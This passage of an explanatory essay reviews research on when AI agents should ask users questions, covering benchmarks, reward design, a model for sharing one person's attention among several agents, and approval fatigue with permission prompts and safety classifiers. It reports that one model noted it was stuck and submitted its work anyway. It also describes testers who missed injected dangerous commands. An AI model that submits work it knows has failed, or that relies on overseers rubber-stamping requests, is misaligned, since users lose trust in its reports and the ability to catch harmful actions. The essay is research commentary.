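They also warn in their summary that an answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. That fits a few cells of the table, such as MCP-Atlas inputs at 90%. On SWE-Bench Pro, where agents repair real programs, even the latest answers helped. This may be because code is easy to rewrite, but some of these repairs took a single action, so all five messages arrived at the same moment. On TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace, agents failed so often even with full instructions that timing made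 no reliable difference.

Late answers wasted work on all three tests. On SWE-Bench Pro, the number of actions that a fully informed agent would not have taken rose from 0.7 with the earliest answer to 10.4 with the latest.

The team separately let three models decide for themselves whether to ask, in 100 TheAgentCompany sessions each:

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question | Successful sessions |
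|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | – |

Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", but every task in these sessions lacked something, so asking in half of them isn't obviously too much. They also judged the models' timing against curves shaped mostly by the other two tests. It is safer to conclude that the three models, all now out of date, differed enormously in how often they asked.

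### Gaps that an agent finds along the way

It makes sense for an agent to ask about the goal before starting, while the user may still be looking at the screen, but it can't ask about missing information until it notices the gap. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps planted in it. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a motor-racing database that never defines "quick". Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the databases, but only about 11% when it saw just the written request.

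To discourage agents from asking about everything, Trinh and colleagues scored their questions on two measures. *Precision* is the share of questions that concern a real gap, and *recall* is the share of gaps that the agent asks about. The combined score is:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions and finds four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so it scores only 14.5%. Unlike a penalty per question, this score does not reflect how much harm each gap would do.

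In the April 2026 results, four leading models solved 67% to 91% of tasks when they had all the information. When they had to ask for it, they solved 5% to 39% of the database tasks and 1% to 9% of the programming tasks. OpenAI's models rarely noticed that information was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 often noticed, but in 45% of one class of failures it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

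Newer models do far better. On 5 December 2026, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.67, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.33 and GPT-6 Astra at 65.32, compared with 38.33 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 9.67 for GPT-5.4. The scores are unlabelled but appear to be the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. Opus 4.6 averaged 24% in April, so the leaderboard and the April results may not be strictly comparable, but the best score on the leaderboard is still about twice that of Opus 4.6.

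Most of the gain must come from better questions, because the researchers chose tasks that models could nearly always solve with full information and almost never without it. Some of the gain could still come from better programming. The score does not show how many needless questions the models asked. Two-thirds of the tasks are public, so developers could have trained on them.

### How often agents ask in real use

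Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined half a million sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. The agent stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests it had some ability to detect its own uncertainty, though Anthropic cautions that some questions may have been unnecessary or come at the wrong moments.

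Claude also sorted the reasons for stopping on each side:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather test results or diagnostics | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
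| To get passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval | 11% | They had changed their requirements | 5% |

Only about half of the agent's stops, the 35% and the 13%, were about what the user wanted. An agent that was better at guessing what the user wanted would still have to stop for other reasons, such as a missing password.

As users gained experience, they moved from approving the agent's actions in advance to watching it work and stepping in. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users (a turn is everything the agent does in response to one message). Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025,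 while success on the hardest tasks doubled.

Independent data show a different balance between questions and interruptions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted it in 4.5%. Baumann and colleagues were surprised that their figure for questions was so much lower than Anthropic's. The two studies covered different people and months and used different models to classify the stops, and neither shows which of these differences explains the gap.

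More often, users let the agent finish and then objected, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. They did this after about 46% of prompts. Baumann and colleagues think agents may be gaining autonomy faster than they learn when to seek guidance. That may be right, but frequent objections don't prove that agents ask too little. Even if a question before every turn would have prevented every objection, the rule for corrections implies that asking each time would save the user effort only if an objection took more than about 2.2 times as much effort as an answer (1 / 0.457). An objection probably doesn't take that much when the agent has misnamed a variable, but it certainly does when the agent has spent an afternoon on the wrong feature.

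The 46% also excludes mistakes that nobody noticed. In the same data, agents rarely signalled uncertainty, and users typically caught errors only when they checked the work themselves.

Some products cut down on requests for permission by having software review risky actions first. Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses a classifier that blocks risky actions and sends the agent an explanation so it can look for a safer way. The company reports that about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at least once. Some of its business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. These figures don't show how much interruptions fell, because the first is a share of chats and the second a share of actions. The 7% also doesn't show how many of the actions that went ahead should have reached a person.

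### Why rewarding finished tasks discourages questions

Developers commonly train agents on tasks with complete instructions and reward correct results. Asking a question can't raise the score on such a task, because the instructions already contain everything the agent needs. If a detail is missing, there is usually nobody in the training environment to supply it.

Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of guessing a missing requirement, and training gives 1 point for a correct result and nothing otherwise. Guessing earns 0.3 points on average, while stopping to ask a question that nobody answers earns nothing, so training makes the agent more likely to guess. But if a wrong result harms the user as much as a right one helps, the same guess is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points to the user, who would prefer the agent to stop. Trinh and colleagues point out that ordinary tests of agents have the same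 flaw, since a lucky guess scores as well as a careful question.

Better prompts and longer reasoning have not reliably fixed this. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that models told to ask when necessary either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that models usually asked less the longer they reasoned. The models seemed to use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to check whether they had understood the question.

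### Training agents to ask

To reward an agent's questions, a developer needs tasks with missing details and someone to supply them. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes one method, which splits a complete request into separate details, removes some, and rewrites the rest to read naturally. A simulated user who has the full request answers the agent's questions, and the agent gets a higher reward the closer its final result is to what that user wanted.

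Rewarding only the final result can be very expensive, because the agent has to finish the whole job to find out whether its questions helped. Several teams therefore reward the question itself. Li, Wu and Meng compare how probable the correct answer looks to a fixed model with and without the user's reply:

reward = log P(correct answer | with reply) − log P(correct answer | without reply)

The reward is about 1.4 when a reply raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.8, and zero when the reply changes nothing. A separate bonus or penalty depends on whether the request was ambiguous. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses a similar measure, the shift in probability towards the user's true goal. These rewards are better than rewarding any drop in uncertainty, because they count a reply only if it points towards the right answer. They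 still leave out the stakes and the user's effort.

Other teams set the points by hand, and those points imply a price for the user's attention. Trinh and colleagues gave an agent 0.3 points for a question about a real gap and took away 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, they added the share of gaps it had found. In a task with four gaps, each find is therefore worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points, and a question pays if its chance *p* of hitting a new gap satisfies:

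0.55*p* > 0.1 × (1 − *p*)

This holds when *p* is above about 15%, so training encourages questions even when more than four in five of them may be useless to the user. *When and What to Ask* (2026) favours asking even more strongly. Its scheme takes away 2 points for answering too early but only 0.8 for a question that misses the point, so when it is too early to answer, even a pointless question scores better than an answer. An agent that is still asking on its last turn also loses 2 points, which stops it from asking forever. These settings may suit a model that hardly ever asks, but they are not estimates of how much questioning people will tolerate.

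Training with such rewards works, at least with simulated users. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 120 tasks. On new tasks, it found more gaps, wasted fewer questions and solved more problems. Training on database tasks also improved its questions about programming, and training on programming tasks improved its questions about databases, so it had learned something more general than a list of typical database gaps. *SpeakRL* (2025) likewise reports that agents completed more tasks after training that rewarded only the quality of their questions.

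Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, give the most detailed results. They trained CLARITI, a small model that only writes questions, and gave the replies to a separate programming agent. They first estimated which kinds of missing information did most to predict failure, and error messages came out on top, though with wide margins of error. The training then rewarded questions that were about useful kinds of information, specific to the problem, not already answered in the request, and within the user's power to answer. They tested it on 250 incomplete bug reports:

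| Who wrote the questions | Questions per report | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI without the reward for answerable questions | 2.5 | 24.4% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but with the complete report | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI fixed only three more bugs than GPT-5, a negligible difference, but it asked about two fewer questions per report. Asking unanswerable questions was nearly as bad as asking none, perhaps because they cluttered the agent's instructions. Even after training, only about 37% of CLARITI's questions had an answer in the complete report. A real user would have had to read the rest too, and might have spent the most time on those, looking for information they didn't have.

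Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted questions, as nearly all these studies do, but Ana may need five seconds to give a version number and an hour to write a minimal example that reproduces the bug. Their simulated user answered both kinds of request instantly. To set the penalty for asking a question, a developer would need to measure how long real users take to answer, how long each question waits for a reply, and how long people then take to get back to what they were doing.

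## How should several agents share one person's attention?

When an agent was unsure which London flight Ana wanted, her answer was worth 2.4 points and giving it took attention worth 1 point, so the agent should ask. Suppose instead that ten agents are working for her, each with a question like that, and she can answer one per minute. While she deals with the first, the other nine wait. If a job loses 0.3 points for every minute it waits behind another agent's question, the totals are:

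| Agents that ask | Gain from answers, minus Ana's effort | Lost by waiting | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 14.0 | 13.5 | 0.5 |

Ana does best if five of the ten agents ask her and the other five act on their best guess. But each agent, calculating alone, would decide to ask, because it leaves out the delay its question causes for the agents behind it in the queue.

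*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) analyses a version of this problem in which agents never guess but may be able to find the answer themselves. In one example, two coding agents work for the same person. One is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The other is building a checkout and needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both answers might be in the project's tests or old bug reports, and each agent may have other work to do while it waits.

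### Searching, working and asking

In the model, each agent has one task and lacks one piece of information. In each period it can search the records, do a unit of work that doesn't depend on the missing information, or wait. It can also send the person a question and carry on searching or working until the reply comes. The person is available in any period with probability *a*, and then answers at most one question. A central controller makes all the decisions, and tries to minimise:

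total cost = Σ (*w* · periods until the task is done + *c* · searches + κ · questions sent) + η · answers given

Here *w* is the loss from each period of delay, so it is higher for urgent tasks. Each search adds a loss of *c*, each notification adds κ because it interrupts the person, and each answer adds η for the person's time. Most single-agent methods used one penalty per question. Separating κ from η matters because an agent can withdraw a question if it finds the answer first, and the person then loses only κ.

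Let *p* be the probability that the information is on record, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

*q*(*k*) = *p*α(1 − α)^*k* / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − α)^*k*)

If *p* is 0.6 and α is 0.5, each failure makes it less likely that there is anything to find:

| Failed searches | Probability that the information is on record | Chance that the next search finds it |
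|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Suppose an agent has finished its other work, has already asked, and the person is away. Another search is worthwhile if:

*q*(*k*) · (η + *w*/*a*) > *c*

The bracketed term is what a successful search saves, namely the person's effort plus an average wait of 1/*a* periods. If *w* and η are both 1, *a* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.1, that term is 3. The fifth search then saves 0.13 on average, which is more than *c*, so it is worth doing, but the sixth saves only 0.07 and isn't.

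If the agent has not yet asked, a successful search would also make the notification unnecessary. With the same numbers, the agent should ask immediately if κ is 1.5 or less. It should search once before asking if κ is 3, and up to six times if κ is 60.

### Why a busy agent may ask sooner

An agent with other work to do might seem to have less reason to hurry its question. Wang and colleagues proved that it can have more. Take a case where one search settles whether the information is on record, with a probability of 0.5 that it is. Let *w*, κ and η all be 1, *c* be 0.1 and *a* be 0.5. If the agent makes the best choices after its first move, the expected costs are:

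| | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

Searching for an answer uses time the agent could spend working, whereas the agent can keep working while a person answers. An agent buying supplies should therefore ask about the acceptable delivery time immediately if it still has prices to compare, but check earlier orders first if it has nothing else to do. In this example, the extra unit of work, comparing prices, raises the probability that the person has to answer from 0.5 to 0.75. When Wang and colleagues allowed repeated searches, one more unit of work raised the expected number of answers in at least 88% of the settings they examined.

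The 3.55 for asking first also depends on the agent being able to withdraw its question. If the person is away, the agent searches, and cancels the question if it finds the answer. If the agent had to give up the search to ask, the figure would rise to 4.00 and the agent should search first.

Withdrawal spares the person some questions, but it can also lead agents to ask more because it reduces the burden of early questions. It lowered the total cost in every setting Wang and colleagues examined, yet in 19% to 40% of those settings the person gave more answers. A product team that judged its agents by how seldom they ask would misjudge both cases.

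### Why no agent-by-agent ranking is always right

If several questions are waiting, an obvious method is to give each one a score, based on its urgency and the chance of finding the answer elsewhere, and have the person start with the highest. Wang and colleagues proved that no such score is always right. Their counterexample has three tasks, which could be jobs that Ana has handed out:

| Task | Loss per minute of delay | Probability that one search finds the answer |
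|---|---|---|
| Flight | 4 | 0.75 |
| Hotel | 1 | 0.10 |
| Gift | 0.5 | 0 |

Ana is available and answers one question per minute. Searches and questions cost very little. If only the flight and hotel agents are waiting, she should answer the flight question first, for an expected cost of 6.10 instead of 6.14. Once the gift agent joins them, she should answer the hotel question first, for an expected cost of 7.36 instead of 7.65.

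The third task changes the order because only Ana can answer the gift question. If she starts with the flight, the hotel agent's search will probably fail, and she will have two more questions to answer. If she starts with the hotel, the flight agent will probably find its own answer, and only the gift question will be left. A score based on each task alone can't rank the flight first without the gift task and the hotel first with it.

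Rankings of this kind have a history in robotics, where researchers have long studied how one operator should divide their time among several robots. Some put the robots' requests in a queue or set thresholds for attending to them. In *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (2021), Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues treated the problem as a *restless bandit*, a set of processes that keep changing whether or not anyone attends to them. Their method calculates a *Whittle index* for each robot, which is the reward for leaving it alone that would make helping and not helping equally good. The operator then helps the robots with the highest indices.

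The counterexample does not contradict Dahiya and colleagues' work, because they presented the index as a practical alternative to the best possible plan, which is much harder to calculate. Wang and colleagues found that approximate rankings can still be useful.

Wang and colleagues cite two studies that dropped the ranking. Cai, Dahiya and colleagues (2022) scheduled robots that could finish alone but went faster with help, and Costen, Gautier and colleagues (2024) had robots bid for an operator whose abilities the system was still learning. Unlike these robots, an agent in the new model can remove its own need for help, even after asking. Its searches also compete with its other work, while the person's help does not.

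### Putting a price on sharing

The best plan for a few tasks is possible to compute exactly, but the number of situations to consider grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues' *Pairwise Coordination Policy* solves only the problems with one or two tasks, and combines the results. For each pair of tasks *i* and *j*, it calculates a price of shared attention:

price(*i*, *j*) = cost when they share one person − cost of *i* with its own person − cost of *j* with its own person

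Suppose two agents can do nothing until they get an answer, their tasks lose 4 and 1 points per period, and the person is available half the time. Leaving out the charges for asking and answering, which are the same either way, the tasks would lose 8 and 2 points on average if each agent had its own person. If the agents share one person, the second task waits two extra periods on average, so the total loss rises from 10 to 12 points.

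For ten tasks, the policy needs ten calculations for single tasks and 45 for pairs. It estimates the future cost of any situation by adding the cost of each task alone and the extra cost of each pair. In each period, it picks the combination of searches, work and questions with the lowest total of immediate and estimated future cost. The estimate is exact when at most two questions remain unresolved. Once no search can succeed, the policy's cost is at most twice the optimum.

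Wang and colleagues tested it on 864 artificial sets of three or four tasks, for which they could also compute the best possible result:

| Policy | Average excess over the optimum | Worst excess | Average saving from using the pairwise policy instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 0.07% | 1.87% | – |
| Same method without the prices | 1.24% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent first | 30.9% | 236% | 18.2% |
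| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138% | 28.7% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 331% | 30.6% |

Most of the 18% to 31% saving comes from weighing searches against questions properly, which the version without prices also does. On average, that version is only about one percentage point further from the optimum. The saving from prices grows with the queue, from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48 in simulations with larger sets. Prices work mainly by making agents search more, because a successful search also frees the person for the other agents.

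The simple rules fail in different circumstances. Always asking for the most urgent answer came within 6.3% of the optimum when the person was always available, but was 60.1% above it when they were available a quarter of the time. Searching once before asking performed poorly when the person was always available, because it delayed questions they could have answered immediately.

### The test with language-model agents

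In a smaller study, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol carried out the tasks. Each agent had to choose the cheapest of four suppliers that could deliver in time, without knowing the deadline. It could extract quotes and calculate costs while the question was open. A search gave it six documents, which might include the real deadline among drafts and outdated versions. A script played the person. Each policy ran on ten sets of four tasks in each of four settings, with these average costs:

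| Person available | Cost of a search | Pairwise | Without prices | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| A quarter of the time | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| A quarter of the time | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

The last row shows how counting other agents' waiting time changes a decision. The first search has a 0.24 probability of success, and success would save a stuck agent 0.5 points of effort and four periods of waiting. The search is therefore worth 0.24 × 4.5 = 1.08 points to that agent, less than the 1.5 points it requires, so an agent that considers only itself doesn't search. If one other agent is also stuck, a successful search saves that agent four periods too, so the search is worth 0.24 × 8.5 = 2.04 points, which is more than it requires.

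The pairwise policy saved an average of 11.2% over the version without prices in that setting. With only ten sets and a standard deviation of 27.2%, this could easily be luck, although it is close to the model's prediction of 9.4%. The agents made no mistakes in any step, and they never decided when to ask. The study therefore tested the scheduling with real model calls, but did not test the harder problem of whether an agent can detect gaps in its knowledge.

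### What the model assumes

The controller needs the probability of finding each answer and the probability of the person being available. Wang and colleagues gave it wrong probabilities on 144 sets of four tasks. The average excess over the optimum rose from 0.10% to at most 0.74%, and the worst case reached 10.3%. When the probability of the person being available was set too low, the version without prices did slightly better than the pairwise policy.

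Agents in the model also never act on a guess. A flight-booking agent, for example, can't reserve a seat and let Ana correct it, though that would often be the better choice when her queue is long. The model further assumes that every answer and every result of a successful search is correct.

In the model, the person is equally likely to be available in every period, whatever happened in the last one. Real people tend to check on their agents, answer several questions in a row and leave. An agent that knew this would try to have its question ready for the start of the next visit. The model also assumes that the tenth answer takes the same effort as the first, and that switching between projects takes none. If Ana needs a minute to remember what the checkout agent was doing, she may do better to answer both of its questions together, even if another agent has a more urgent one.

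### People who run many agents

Running several agents at once is common among heavy users but not yet among users in general. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 10% of people who use Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, manage three or more at once at some point each week. Doing so all day is rarer. In Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, even people who had run many agents at once spent over 80% of their active time on a single agent, while the others typically sat idle or did simple jobs.

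The most detailed account of the resulting queues comes from inside an AI company. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) reported that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked, and called human attention the bottleneck. In *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) highlighted the report's findings that agents spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person, and that the share of sessions employees devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%.

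The 80% may be less alarming than it sounds. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, noticed that the report never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Wang and colleagues' model penalizes delays to tasks, but not idle time itself. An agent that gets stuck at midnight and waits until nine has been idle for nine hours, but the wait may do no harm if nobody needs the result before the afternoon.

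Deciding which delays matter requires knowing how urgent each request is, and agents are bad at conveying this. Hochstein quotes an engineer who compared them to children who call for help with equal alarm whether they want a juice box opened or are bleeding from a cut finger. The pairwise policy takes each task's urgency as given. If agents supplied the urgency ratings themselves and rated everything as urgent, the policy would order their questions almost arbitrarily.

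Some people have built their own sorting systems. Anthropic's employees have tried an agent that triages requests from other agents. In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, Groth (2026) describes giving each of his projects one agent that starts and coordinates the others and acts as his main contact, but does no building itself. At first, each thread's title also carried a green mark if work was ready for his decision, yellow if the agent needed his input and red if it was stuck, but he later dropped them. OpenTable's customer-service agents, which Wang and colleagues mention, follow rules for passing cases to staff, and the company can adjust the thresholds when it is short of people. This is a crude way to ration attention, since the threshold rises for every agent at once.

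### When people stop reading the requests

Many of an agent's requests are only for permission, for example to run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who get too many of these requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told the program to stop asking about shell commands.

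Anthropic then hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while an automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of that drop may be because people who click quickly see more requests, so they are overrepresented later in the sessions.

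Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful. The comparison also leaves out how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked. Simon Willison, a programmer who accepts that approval fatigue is real, pointed out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Having the testers check everything as well would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they caught just six commands that the classifier missed.

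The queueing model leaves out this effect because it assumes that an unnecessary question delays the others but doesn't affect the quality of the answers. If a dangerous command would do $1,000 of damage, a drop in the catch rate from 17% to 5% adds $120 to the expected damage each time an agent proposes one. Part of that $120 should be counted as a cost of each routine request that came before the command.

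Sorting requests before they reach a person reduces the demand on their attention. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, describes a prototype that used a small model to check each proposed action, automatically approving the routine 90% and sending sensitive ones to a person on Slack. When a classifier blocks an action in Claude Code's auto mode, the agent usually looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user about each action.

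If an agent makes 200 requests a day, a sorter like Nuro's would leave 20 for a person to review, well below the 50 at which testers did worst. But the testers missed more than four-fifths of the dangerous commands even early on, so reducing the number of requests may not be enough. People seem to read some kinds of request more closely than others. When Claude Code presented a plan for approval instead of a single command, users rejected 39% of the plans.
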